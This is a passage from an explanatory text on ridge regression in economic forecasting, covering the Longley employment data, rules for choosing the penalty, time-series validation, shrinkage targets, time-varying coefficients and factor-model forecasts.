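Real data don't come with the true coefficients that made it easy to tell when ridge helped in the survey examples. The best-known test case for collinear regression is a table of annual US figures that J. W. Longley published in 1967 to check the accuracy of computer programs. The target is total employment, and the six predictors are the GNP price deflator, GNP, the number of unemployed, the size of the armed forces, the population aged 14 and over, and the calendar year. The regression explains each year's employment using predictors from the same year, so it fits past data rather than forecasting.

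The rows below come from *Longley.dat*, a file that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes for checking software. Counts of people are in thousands.

| Year | Employment | Deflator | GNP ($ billion) | Unemployed | Armed forces | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 60,323 | 83.0 | 234.3 | 2,356 | 1,590 | 107,608 |
| 1953 | 64,989 | 99.0 | 365.4 | 1,870 | 3,547 | 115,094 |
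| 1954 | 63,761 | 100.0 | 363.1 | 3,578 | 3,350 | 116,219 |
| 1958 | 66,513 | 110.8 | 444.5 | 4,681 | 2,637 | 121,950 |
| 1962 | 70,551 | 116.9 | 554.9 | 4,007 | 2,827 | 130,081 |

The deflator, GNP, population and the year all trend upwards. Their pairwise correlations are between 0.979 and 0.995, and each has a correlation of at least 0.96 with employment. Unemployment and the armed forces follow the trend more loosely. Unemployment has a positive correlation with employment (0.50) because both grew over the period, although they moved in opposite directions in recessions such as 1954.

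### The least-squares fit

NIST certifies the coefficients and standard errors in the next table. The variance inflation factors come from Friendly's *Generalized Ridge Trace Plots* (2011). Each coefficient gives the change in employment, in thousands, for a one-unit change in the predictor, with GNP in millions of dollars.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | Inflation factor |
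|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflator | 15.1 | 84.9 | 0.18 | 136 |
| GNP | −0.036 | 0.033 | −1.07 | 1,789 |
| Unemployed | −2.02 | 0.49 | −4.14 | 34 |
| Armed forces | −1.03 | 0.21 | −4.82 | 3.6 |
| Population | −0.051 | 0.226 | −0.23 | 399 |
| Year | 1,829 | 455 | 4.02 | 759 |

The equation explains 99.5% of the variance of employment, but it has a negative GNP coefficient when most economists would expect a positive one. Taken literally, an extra $1 billion of GNP is associated with 36,000 fewer people in work. The year coefficient implies 1.8 million extra jobs a year, but employment grew by only 0.68 million a year. If these coefficients are wrong, their errors largely cancel as long as GNP keeps growing year by year.

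Some coefficients are still estimated precisely despite the collinearity. The year has a variance inflation factor of 759, yet its coefficient is four standard errors from zero because the equation's errors are so small. The coefficients on unemployment and the armed forces are also clearly negative. These t-statistics rest on only nine degrees of freedom and assume uncorrelated errors. *Advanced Collinearity Diagnostics for Longley Data* reports a first-order autocorrelation of −0.35 in the residuals, which is not alarming in a sample of 16.

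An inflation factor also shows how much a predictor moved independently of the others. Regressing GNP on the other five predictors leaves residuals with a standard deviation of $2.35 billion, or 0.6% of average GNP. Doing the same for the year leaves residuals with a standard deviation of about nine weeks. Least squares can estimate the separate roles of GNP and time only from these residuals.

### Dropping a year, disturbing the data

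*Estimating the Regression Model by Least Squares*, a chapter of William Greene's econometrics textbook, leaves unemployment and population out of the regression. Greene fits this version with and without 1962, a year that does not look unusual.

| Predictor | 1947–1961 | 1947–1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | −722 | −576 |
| Deflator | −181 | −19.8 |
| GNP | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Armed forces | −0.075 | −0.010 |

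Without 1962, the deflator coefficient is nine times as large and the armed forces coefficient seven times as large. Greene calls this a dramatic effect, but the proportional changes exaggerate it because both coefficients are close to zero in the full sample. The deflator coefficient has a full-sample standard error of about 139, so it moved by 1.2 standard errors. The armed forces coefficient moved by a fifth of its standard error. Changes of this size are to be expected given the standard errors.

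The choice of predictors matters more than the choice of years. In Greene's four-predictor equation, GNP has a positive coefficient and the year a negative one, the reverse of their signs in the six-predictor equation. Because the four-predictor equation leaves out unemployment, the GNP coefficient reflects the business cycle as well as the trend.

Errors in the data are another source of instability. Beaton, Rubin and Barone argue in *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions* (1972, published in a journal in 1976) that even a numerically perfect solution is likely to be an unreasonable estimate for this problem. In their view, the accuracy of the data and the suitability of the model can matter more than the accuracy of the arithmetic.

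Even small errors in the year could change the coefficients substantially. Suppose the dates contained random errors of up to half a year either way, as if someone had rounded them to whole years. On average, this would add 0.0037 to the year's diagonal entry in the correlation matrix. Noise in a predictor therefore acts on average like a small ridge penalty on that predictor alone. With only that entry changed, the standardised coefficient on the year falls from 2.48 to 0.65, and the one on GNP goes from −1.01 to +1.23.

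Calendar years contain no such rounding error, and the other series have enough digits that rounding changes almost nothing. Measurement error is a more realistic concern. Random errors in GNP with a standard deviation of 0.6% would be as large as its independent variation and would halve its coefficient on average.

### Reading the ridge trace

A ridge trace plots every coefficient against the penalty. Friendly (2013), in *The Generalized Ridge Trace Plot*, credits it to a second 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard. Analysts usually look for the smallest penalty at which the coefficients have stabilized and their signs seem reasonable.

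*Ridge Regression for Longley Data Using SYSTAT's Matrix Module* (1999) tabulates the ridge trace for standardised series. The left column is the ridge constant, the amount added to the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Multiplying it by 16, the number of observations, gives λ, so a constant of 0.03 corresponds to a λ of 0.48.

| Ridge constant | Deflator | GNP | Unemployed | Armed forces | Population | Year |
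|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | −1.014 | −0.538 | −0.205 | −0.101 | 2.480 |
| 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.338 | −0.301 | −0.120 | 0.090 | 0.568 |
| 0.03 | 0.263 | 0.335 | −0.262 | −0.090 | 0.202 | 0.378 |
| 0.05 | 0.265 | 0.325 | −0.234 | −0.069 | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| 0.09 | 0.259 | 0.308 | −0.190 | −0.038 | 0.237 | 0.290 |

Most of the change in the coefficients happens before the penalty reaches 0.01, by which point the coefficient on year has shrunk by more than three quarters. Friendly's 2011 figures cover this range on a finer grid. Converted to the table's scale, they show the GNP coefficient changing sign just below 0.001. The population coefficient first becomes more negative, reaching about −0.30, and turns positive only after 0.005. This can happen because each coefficient combines components that shrink at different rates.

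At these small penalties, Friendly finds that almost all the shrinkage is in the two weakest directions, which together account for 0.05% of the variation in the predictors. GNP, the year and population contribute most to the weakest direction. At a penalty of 0.03, ridge keeps only 1% of the least-squares estimate in that direction, 8% in the second weakest and 33% in the third weakest. The equation then has 3.3 effective degrees of freedom, down from six.

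From a penalty of about 0.02 onwards, the coefficients on the four trending series look stable, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The coefficients on unemployment and the armed forces keep changing, and the armed forces coefficient shrinks by more than half between 0.03 and 0.09. With a large enough penalty, both would turn positive, and the equation would then associate higher unemployment with higher employment. This is because ridge coefficients eventually become proportional to each predictor's simple correlation with the target, and those correlations are positive here.

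The flattening is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the component coefficients flatten out as the penalty $\lambda$ rises in any dataset, whether or not they are near the truth. If $d$ is the eigenvalue of a component and $a$ its least-squares coefficient, the ridge coefficient changes with the penalty at a rate of $-da/(d+\lambda)^2$, which always shrinks in size as $\lambda$ rises. Jensen and Ramirez (2012), in *Variations on Ridge Traces in Regression*, describe a related problem with the naval hospital data. A textbook had declared the coefficients stable because they barely differed between neighbouring penalties, but this is true of any continuous curve if the penalties are close enough. These penalties were only 0.00005 apart, and the coefficients were still changing fast per unit of penalty.

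Friendly objects that the plot shows the coefficients moving but not the gain in precision, which is the reason for moving them. In these data, a constant of only 0.005 reduces the total estimated variance of the coefficients by 97% compared with least squares. The trace is useful for finding which coefficients depend on the weak directions, but it is a poor guide to how much to shrink, for which formal rules exist.

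### Ridge against a shorter equation

*Comparison of Ridge Estimates with OLS Estimates of Full and Reduced Models* (2002) compares the ridge solution at a ridge parameter of 0.03 with least squares using all six predictors and using only three. The table also gives standard errors, the share of variance explained, and a second three-predictor equation with GNP in place of the year. All coefficients are standardised.

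| | Least squares, six predictors (standard error) | Ridge, 0.03 | Least squares with year | Least squares with GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflator | 0.046 (0.261) | 0.263 | – | – |
| GNP | −1.014 (0.948) | 0.335 | – | 1.154 |
| Unemployed | −0.538 (0.130) | −0.262 | −0.391 | −0.212 |
| Armed forces | −0.205 (0.042) | −0.090 | −0.153 | −0.096 |
| Population | −0.101 (0.448) | 0.202 | – | – |
| Year | 2.480 (0.617) | 0.378 | 1.297 | – |
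| R² | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

The signs of the ridge coefficients look plausible. Employment rises with GNP and population and falls with unemployment and the size of the armed forces. The 2002 comparison says that ridge seems to "spread out" the effect over all the predictors. The coefficients of the four trending series add up to 1.41 under least squares and 1.18 under ridge, close to the 1.30 for the year on its own in the shorter equation. The two methods therefore give roughly the same estimate for a move in the whole trend, but they divide it differently among the series. Ridge divides it fairly evenly because that keeps the sum of squared coefficients low. The positive coefficient on GNP is therefore mostly a share of the common trend, and it would be a mistake to treat its sign as a finding about GNP itself.

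Although its coefficients are more plausible, the ridge equation leaves three times as much variance unexplained as least squares with the same predictors, and nearly twice as much as the three-predictor equation that includes the year. Ridge also changes the coefficients that least squares had estimated well. It halves the unemployment coefficient, a change of 2.1 standard errors, and shifts the armed forces coefficient by 2.7 standard errors and the year coefficient by 3.4. The last two end up outside their least-squares 95% confidence intervals.

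Someone who loses a job moves from the count of people in work to the count of unemployed people, which suggests about one fewer person in work for each additional unemployed person. The same accounting suggests about one fewer for each additional soldier. Least squares associates each additional unemployed person with 2.0 fewer people in work and each additional soldier with 1.0 fewer. The ridge figures are 1.0 and 0.45, so ridge moves the unemployment coefficient towards the accounting benchmark and the military coefficient away from it.

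The unemployment coefficient falls so far because unemployment and GNP are strongly related, with a partial correlation of −0.95 when the other four predictors are held constant. This makes economic sense, since GNP below trend and high unemployment are two signs of the same recession. When ridge moves the GNP coefficient from negative to positive, the GNP term accounts for part of the recession effect, and a smaller unemployment coefficient is enough to account for the rest. The smaller coefficient is therefore not evidence that unemployment matters less.

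The three-predictor equation with the year avoids most of these difficulties. All its inflation factors are below 4, its coefficients lie within the 95% intervals from the full equation, and an F-test does not reject leaving out the other three predictors (F = 1.75, against a 5% threshold of 3.86). On this sample it looks better than ridge at 0.03. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because its three predictors are the ones with the largest t-statistics in the same data. The results also depend on which trending series is kept. With GNP in place of the year, the unemployment coefficient changes from −0.39 to −0.21, since GNP already reflects the business cycle. The ridge estimate, −0.26, lies between the two.

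Friendly likens ridge to "palliative care" for collinear data and thinks that redefining the variables, for example by dividing them by GNP or population, is often more effective. That would suit these data, because population growth alone pushes up several of the series.

### What sixteen years cannot settle

The data leave little doubt that employment grew with the trend and fell below it when unemployment was high or the armed forces were large. They cannot show whether output, population, prices or something else that grew steadily caused the trend. The year is only a proxy for that cause. More data of the same kind would help only slowly, since it would take about 28,600 years of data to estimate the GNP coefficient as precisely as 16 years of uncorrelated predictors would allow.

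The gap in the evidence matters for questions about GNP alone. Suppose GNP in 1962 had been 5% lower, with the other five predictors unchanged. The least-squares equation implies 1.0 million more people in work, with a standard error of 0.9 million. The ridge equation implies 330,000 fewer, and the three-predictor equation with the year implies no change. A fall of that size is about twelve times the standard deviation of GNP's movements independent of the other predictors, so we can't use the 16 years of data to choose between these answers.

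## How much to shrink, and towards what

The ridge trace for the Longley data showed which coefficients depend on the penalty but did not clearly show which penalty to use. Formal rules calculate one from the data. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) points out that the best penalty depends on the unknown strength of the signal as well as on the correlations between the predictors, so none of these rules can find it exactly.

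### Four ways to calculate λ

**Plug-in formulas.** If the predictors were uncorrelated, the best penalty would be $K\sigma^2/\sum\beta_k^2$. In 1975 Hoerl, Kennard and Baldwin proposed replacing the unknown quantities with their least-squares estimates:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{K s^2}{\sum_k b_k^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated error variance. Karabatsos (2014), in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression*, notes that the formula needs no search, but may be far from the best choice when predictors are correlated and does not exist when they outnumber the observations. Collinearity also biases it, because overlong least-squares coefficient vectors make the denominator too large and the penalty too small. In the two-survey regression with true coefficients of (0.5, 0), the true values would give a penalty of 8. The average squared length of the least-squares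 estimates, 0.66, gives 3.

**Generalised cross-validation.** Leave-one-out cross-validation drops one observation, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing outcome and repeats this for every observation. Ridge needs no refitting, because the error for a dropped observation equals its ordinary residual $e_t$ divided by $1-H_{tt}$, where $H_{tt}$ measures how strongly the fitted value for period $t$ depends on that period's own outcome. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each $H_{tt}$ with the average, which is the effective degrees of freedom divided by $T$:

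$$\text{GCV}(\lambda)=\frac1T\sum_t\left(\frac{e_t}{1-\text{df}(\lambda)/T}\right)^2.$$

A larger penalty increases the residuals but reduces the correction for flexibility, and the forecaster chooses the λ with the lowest total. This avoids estimating $\sigma^2$ separately. Karabatsos warns that generalized cross-validation (GCV) tends to overfit. Tew, Boley and Schmidt (*Bayes beats Cross Validation*, 2023) add that the leave-one-out curve can have several minima, some of which are very poor choices of λ.

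In K-fold cross-validation, the forecaster divides the observations into five or ten groups, fits the equation to all but one group, and measures its errors on the group left out. The forecaster repeats this for each group and each candidate penalty, then chooses the penalty with the lowest average squared error. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The choice depends on how the observations are grouped and which penalties the forecaster tries.

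**Marginal likelihood.** Under the Bayesian reading of ridge, the least-squares coefficient on component $i$ varies around zero with variance

$$v_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{d_i},$$

where the first term is the prior variance of the true coefficient and the second is estimation error. The rule takes the λ that makes the observed estimates most probable, by minimising $\sum(\ln v_i+a_i^2/v_i)$. Unlike the plug-in formula, it allows for the noise in weak directions. However, it relies on the assumption that coefficients are about equally large in every direction, and it estimates a variance from only $K$ draws.

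The next table applies three of the rules to the two unlucky samples from earlier, in which the true coefficients were (0.5, 0). The calculations assume an error variance of 1 and a least-squares sum of squared residuals of 48. The errors shown are the estimates' squared distances from the true coefficients.

| | λ for estimates (1.2, −0.7) | Error | λ for estimates (−0.2, 0.7) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
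| Least squares | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Hoerl, Kennard and Baldwin | 1.0 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 0.37 |
| GCV | 0.75 | 0.46 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Marginal likelihood | 2.7 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 0.24 |
| Best fixed penalty | 8 | 0.002 | 8 | 0.26 |

The least-squares errors are equally large in both samples, but in the first sample they widen the gap between the coefficients, which looks like a strong signal in the weak direction. All three rules therefore shrink less there, even though that sample needs at least as much shrinkage as the second. The data also provide little information about λ. In the first sample, the GCV score at λ = 5 is less than 2% above its minimum.

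The existence theorem's guarantee applies to a λ fixed in advance but not to an estimated λ, which varies with the same errors that affect the coefficient estimates. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, −1), for which any penalty above about 1.25 increases the coefficient error. A sample gives estimates of (0.5, −0.5), which understate the difference between the coefficients by little more than one standard error. The plug-in formula sets a larger penalty when the estimates are smaller, so it gives a penalty of 4, and ridge shrinks estimates that were already too small to (0.19, −0.19).

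### How the rules compare

Luqman, Bhatti and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing multicollinearity in general linear model*, compared eleven existing plug-in formulas and two of their own on 10,000 simulated samples per setting. With four predictors, correlations of 0.95, 50 observations and an error standard deviation of 2, least squares had an average squared coefficient error of 10.3. The Hoerl, Kennard and Baldwin formula reduced this to 2.9, but setting all the coefficients to zero would have given an error of only 1, because the true coefficients had a squared length of 1.

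The better of the two new formulas achieved 0.06. With so much noise in the weak directions, an error that low is possible only if nearly all of the true coefficient vector lies along the strongest direction, as it does when the predictors have equal coefficients. Heavy shrinkage is then almost free. The same formula could do badly if the target depended on a gap between predictors, and the simulations include neither cross-validation nor forecasts. (As printed, the formula gives a smaller penalty as collinearity worsens. This is hard to reconcile with the results, so its eigenvalue ratio may be upside down.)

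Tew and colleagues compared leave-one-out cross-validation with a Bayesian rule related to marginal likelihood on 24 real datasets, mostly outside economics. With the original predictors, the two usually forecast about equally well. The differences were larger when they added products and powers of the predictors. On one dataset with 730 training observations and 10,693 terms, the Bayesian rule had an out-of-sample R² of 0.19, while cross-validation over a wide range of penalties had −6.22, far worse than forecasting the average. Excluding very small penalties, which had caused the poor forecasts, raised cross-validation's R² to −0.18. On another dataset, the Bayesian rule did worse, with −1.38 against roughly zero for cross-validation, so neither rule is always reliable. The choice between them seems to matter most when predictors greatly outnumber observations.

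### Why shuffled validation misleads

Ordinary cross-validation assumes that the observations it leaves out are independent of the rest. This assumption fails when monthly data are used to predict growth over the next twelve months. Neighbouring targets share eleven of their twelve months, so if monthly shocks are independent, their errors have a correlation of 0.92. The predictors also change little from one month to the next. If January is in the test group while December and February are in the training data, an equation that fits the noise in those two months will also seem to predict January. The validation error is then too low, especially for small penalties, which biases the choice towards them.

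Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, show mathematically that generalized cross-validation (GCV) misjudges ridge's out-of-sample error when observations are correlated. They also show that testing close to the training period overstates accuracy further ahead. Their corrected version of GCV works if the errors and the predictors have the same correlation over time, which forecasters have little reason to expect.

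A simpler remedy is to leave a gap between the test point and the training data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version of leave-one-out that also removes several observations on each side of the test point. In the twelve-month example, the gap would have to be at least eleven months to remove the overlap. For forecasts one period ahead, a gap may be unnecessary. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to regression commands for the program Stata, cites a proof that K-fold validation remains valid for autoregressions if their errors are uncorrelated, which usually requires including enough lags.

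Ordinary K-fold validation works better in actual forecasts than the theory suggests. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) forecast five US variables at five horizons over almost 40 years. K-fold validation and the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each extra degree of freedom, gave better forecasts on average than the other ways of tuning. This is compatible with the theory because K-fold can underestimate the forecast error for every value of λ and still rank those values well. It also tests on every observation, which gives it more errors to compare than time-ordered schemes have. K-fold can therefore be a reasonable way to choose λ, but its score is a poor estimate of forecast accuracy.

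### Moving forward through time

An expanding-window scheme imitates what the forecaster could have done at each date $T$. With monthly data from 1980 and a twelve-month horizon, it could run as follows.

1. At the end of December 1999, standardise the predictors using only their values up to that date. Fit ridge with each candidate penalty. The last usable observation pairs the predictors of December 1998 with growth up to December 1999.
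2. Forecast growth for the year to December 2000 from the predictors of December 1999, and record each penalty's squared error.
3. Move forward one month, refit and forecast again, until the forecasts reach December 2012.
4. Choose the penalty with the lowest average squared error.
5. Keep that penalty, continue refitting the coefficients every month, and measure accuracy on forecasts made from December 2012 onwards.

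The last step needs a separate period because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Using whole-sample means to standardise in the first step would leak later information into earlier forecasts. *Beyond Greenwashing* (2026), a study of international capital flows, prevents this by recalculating the means from each training window.

These schemes can provide very little evidence about λ. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) chose a ridge penalty of 6.9 for its September 2024 estimate, using quarterly data beginning in March 2015. It divided the data into ten blocks and tested on the last quarter of each, so the choice was based on at most ten errors. With normally distributed errors, an average of ten squared errors has a standard error of 45% of its expected value. Comparisons between penalties are less noisy because all the penalties are tested on the same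 quarters, but a second decimal place in the chosen penalty would not be meaningful.

*Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that if the test period contains a crisis and the validation period does not, the scheme tunes the model for normal times. A forecaster who expects a structural break cannot simply shrink more, because the best penalty can rise or fall. In the survey regression, if the correlation between the surveys falls from 0.95 to zero, the best penalty rises from about 6 to 16 with true coefficients of (0.5, 0.3) but falls from about 4.6 to 3.1 with coefficients of (0.5, −0.3). A fixed-length window that drops old data as it moves forward adapts sooner to a break but leaves fewer observations for estimation.

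### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The candidate penalties normally start just above zero, which can exclude the best one when predictors outnumber observations. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies cases where the best penalty is zero or negative, and cites earlier experiments that found such cases in real data.

The explanation is that a large number of irrelevant predictors already shrinks the coefficients on the useful ones, since they absorb part of the fit. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) expresses their effect as an implicit penalty $\lambda_w$. If $K$ now counts only the useful predictors, the best additional penalty is approximately

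$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{\sum\beta_k^2}-\lambda_w.$$

If the best total penalty is 8 and the irrelevant predictors already contribute 10, the best explicit penalty is −2, which undoes some of the shrinkage. The existence theorem does not rule this out, because it requires a unique least-squares estimate and so does not cover regressions with more predictors than observations. If the predictors contain no signal, shrinkage causes no bias and the best penalty is infinite. Because the best penalty can be negative or infinite, forecasters should widen the range of penalties they search whenever the best one they find lies at its edge.

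### Units change the forecast

Unlike least-squares forecasts, ridge forecasts depend on the predictors' units. Multiplying the first survey's values by ten means its coefficient can be a tenth as large for the same effect, so ridge penalizes that effect only a hundredth as much. The table shows what happens in the first unlucky sample at a penalty of 5. Coefficients are per standard deviation, and forecasts are deviations from average growth.

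| First survey | Ridge coefficients | Forecast at (1, 1) | Forecast at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times standardised values | (0.86, −0.34) | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Standardised | (0.55, −0.08) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| A tenth of standardised values | (0.02, 0.39) | 0.40 | −0.37 |

When the surveys disagree, the units they are measured in determine whether ridge regression predicts above-average or below-average growth. Standardising the predictors removes this dependence on units, but it assumes that a typical move in one predictor is as likely to matter as a typical move in any other.

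Statistical programs can scale the penalty differently, so a Columbia University guide to ridge regression warns against choosing a penalty in SAS and then using it in R.

### Zero is a choice

Ridge shrinks a forecast towards a different value depending on whether the equation predicts the inflation rate or its change. Suppose inflation is 5% and has averaged 2%. A very large penalty shrinks the coefficients in either equation to zero, leaving only the intercept. The equation for the rate then forecasts a return to the 2% average, while the equation for the change forecasts that inflation will stay at roughly 5%, provided that it had no trend in the sample.

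A forecaster can also choose a different target openly. If the penalty applies to the distance from a vector $b_0$ instead of from zero, the solution is

$$b_\lambda=(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}(X'y+\lambda b_0).$$

Along each component, the estimate is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate and the target, and the shrinkage factor is the weight on the least-squares estimate.

The best-known example is the Minnesota prior for vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from past values of all of them. With seven series and five lags, every equation has 35 slope coefficients. For series in levels, the traditional version shrinks the coefficient on each series' own first lag towards one and all the others towards zero. With heavy shrinkage, the forecast for each series is then close to its latest value plus any constant drift. For growth rates, forecasters often shrink all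 the coefficients towards zero.

Ballarin (2023), in *Ridge Regularized Estimation of VAR Models for Inference*, shows that the resulting estimates are a form of ridge with unequal penalties. In the equation for series $j$, a common version gives the coefficient on lag $i$ of series $k$ the prior variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{i^2}\ \text{ if } k=j,\qquad \theta\,\frac{\tau^2}{i^2}\,\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_k^2}\ \text{ if } k\neq j.$$

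A small $\tau$ means heavy shrinkage, $\theta$ is a number between zero and one, and the ratio of error variances adjusts for units. Since the penalty is inversely proportional to the prior variance, the fourth own lag has 16 times the penalty of the first. With $\theta=0.25$ and equal error variances, the fourth lag of another series has 64 times the penalty of the first own lag. These penalties reflect the belief that recent values matter most and that a series' own past predicts its future better than other series do.

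Ballarin considers the random-walk target too strong for many applications, but a target of zero inadequate for series that change slowly. Unequal penalties can also have side effects. In a simulated two-series example, Ballarin penalised only the first lags. Their coefficients shrank, but those on the second lags grew, because the lags were correlated and part of the effect shifted to the unpenalised ones.

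### Shrinking changes over time

Shrinkage can also apply to how much a coefficient changes. Economists often suspect that relationships drift, for example that inflation responds differently to unemployment than it did decades ago. A common model gives every period its own coefficients and assumes that they follow a random walk, $\beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+u_t$. Goulet Coulombe (2018), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, shows that estimating this model amounts to minimising

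$$\sum_t(y_t-x_t'\beta_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\lVert\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

This becomes an ordinary ridge problem if we write each period's coefficient as a starting value plus all the changes up to that date. The change in quarter 20 then multiplies an artificial predictor that is zero before quarter 20 and equal to the original series from then on. Ridge shrinks the changes towards zero and penalizes the starting values more lightly. The penalty λ is proportional to the error variance divided by the variance of the changes, so it determines how fast the coefficients can drift.

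If the coefficients can change each quarter, two surveys over 50 quarters require 100 coefficients. An equivalent form of the ridge solution keeps the calculation quick by inverting a matrix with one row per observation instead of one per coefficient. Goulet Coulombe used this form to estimate about 4,600 coefficients in a study of Canadian monetary policy. In forecasting tests, letting the coefficients drift made forecasts of interest rates and inflation considerably more accurate.

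Goulet Coulombe tunes λ with K-fold validation, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends leaving out whole blocks of consecutive periods. A very large penalty flattens every coefficient path, and models with many predictors usually need a larger penalty. A flat path in a large model is weak evidence that the relationship was stable, because the penalty could have produced it.

The same caution applies to the size and sign of an ordinary ridge coefficient. In the first unlucky survey sample, a penalty of 5 and a target of (0, 0) give coefficients of (0.55, −0.08). A forecaster who trusts the second survey more and sets the target at (0, 0.5) gets (0.40, 0.10) from the same data. When both surveys are one standard deviation above average, the two forecasts are almost the same, 0.48 and 0.50. The second coefficient changes sign because two-thirds of the estimated difference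 between the surveys' coefficients comes from the target.

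## Why ridge suits data driven by common factors

Ridge does badly when the target depends on a combination of predictors that varies little, such as the gap between two surveys that usually move together. Economists often describe macroeconomic data with a factor model, which rules this case out by assuming that a few unobserved forces, such as the strength of demand or the stance of monetary policy, move most series at once and that the target depends on the same forces.

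### Many small coefficients

If the vector $F_t$ contains the factors, the model is

$$x_t=\Lambda F_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+h}=\gamma'F_t+v_{t+h}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The vector $u_t$ is noise specific to each series, such as a strike in one industry or a sampling error in one survey, and $v_{t+h}$ is the part of the target that today's data cannot predict. The noise $u_t$ is unrelated to the target, so an indicator is useful only for the information it contains about the factors.

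A forecaster who could observe the factors would ignore the indicators. Everyone else has to combine them. With a single factor of variance one, and noise that is unrelated across series, the best coefficient on series $k$ is

$$\beta_k=\gamma\,\frac{\ell_k/\omega_k}{1+\sum_j \ell_j^2/\omega_j},$$

where $\ell_k$ is its loading and $\omega_k$ the variance of its noise. Series that follow the factor closely get larger coefficients. But the denominator adds up the information in all the series, so each new informative series reduces the coefficients on the others. The best forecast is a kind of average of many noisy readings of the same thing.

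Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and that each standardised indicator shares half its variance with the factor, so that any two indicators have a correlation of 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much error variance the forecaster adds by using the indicators instead of the factor, before any estimation error.

| Indicators | Each coefficient | Sum of squared coefficients | Added error variance |
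|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

With 100 indicators, no coefficient is zero and none matters much by itself. Statisticians call such a model dense; in a sparse model, only a few coefficients differ from zero. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, prove a general version of this result for several factors. The sum of squared coefficients and the added error variance both shrink at least as fast as $1/\psi$, where $\psi$ measures the strength of the factors (here the sum of squared loadings, which is half the number of indicators). The proof requires $\psi$ to grow without limit as series are added, but some series can be pure noise.

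The result fails if the noise in a particular series helps to predict the target. In the extreme case, where the target is identical to one of the indicators, that indicator has a coefficient of one and all the others have coefficients of zero.

### How three methods weight the components

Principal components estimate the factors, since the combinations that vary most are the ones in which many series move together. In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) write the forecasts of three methods as weighted sums of the components' least-squares contributions. Least squares gives every component a weight of one. Principal component regression gives the first few a weight of one and the rest zero. Ridge uses the shrinkage factor $d/(d+\lambda)$, which declines smoothly as $d$ falls.

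For standardised predictors the eigenvalues sum to $KT$, so a component that accounts for a share $s$ of the total variation has $d=sKT$. Its ridge weight is therefore

$$\frac{sT}{sT+\lambda/K}.$$

The next table applies this formula to 108 observations, the number available from ten years of monthly data at a twelve-month horizon. The shares of variation are illustrative.

| Component (share of variation) | Least squares | Ten components | Ridge, λ = K/2 | Ridge, λ = K | Ridge, λ = 10K |
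|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (30%) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 2nd (10%) | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 5th (3%) | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 15th (1%) | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 60th (0.1%) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Component regression with ten components keeps the tenth in full and drops the eleventh, even if they account for almost the same share of the variation. The forecaster also has to decide how many factors there are. Liao and colleagues note that standard criteria usually select eight to ten in a large US monthly dataset, and that these explain only 50–62% of the variation. Ridge avoids that decision, but it keeps some of the noise in the minor components and shrinks the leading ones slightly.

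De Mol and colleagues warn that component regression shares ridge's weakness when the target depends on a component far down the list.

### A test on 131 US series

De Mol and colleagues compared the methods on 131 monthly US series from January 1959 to December 2003. The series cover output, employment, prices, wages, money, share prices, exchange rates, interest rates and surveys. They transformed the series to remove trends, then forecast the growth of industrial production and the change in annual consumer price inflation over the next twelve months. Each month they re-estimated every equation on the latest ten years of data. This leaves fewer observations than predictors, so least squares has no unique solution.

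The benchmark is a random walk with drift, which predicts average growth for production and roughly unchanged inflation. The table gives mean squared forecast errors relative to this benchmark, so a figure below one is an improvement. For each method, it shows a setting with the lowest error over the whole period.

| Target and method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, 10 components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
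| Production, ridge with λ = 141 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Production, lasso with 10 variables | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Inflation, 3 components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Inflation, ridge with λ = 528 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Inflation, lasso with 10 variables | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

Over the whole period, all three methods had errors roughly 40–45% lower than the benchmark's. Component regression did best, using ten components for production and three for inflation, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to choose those numbers. With 75 components, its relative errors rose to 1.56 and 1.69.

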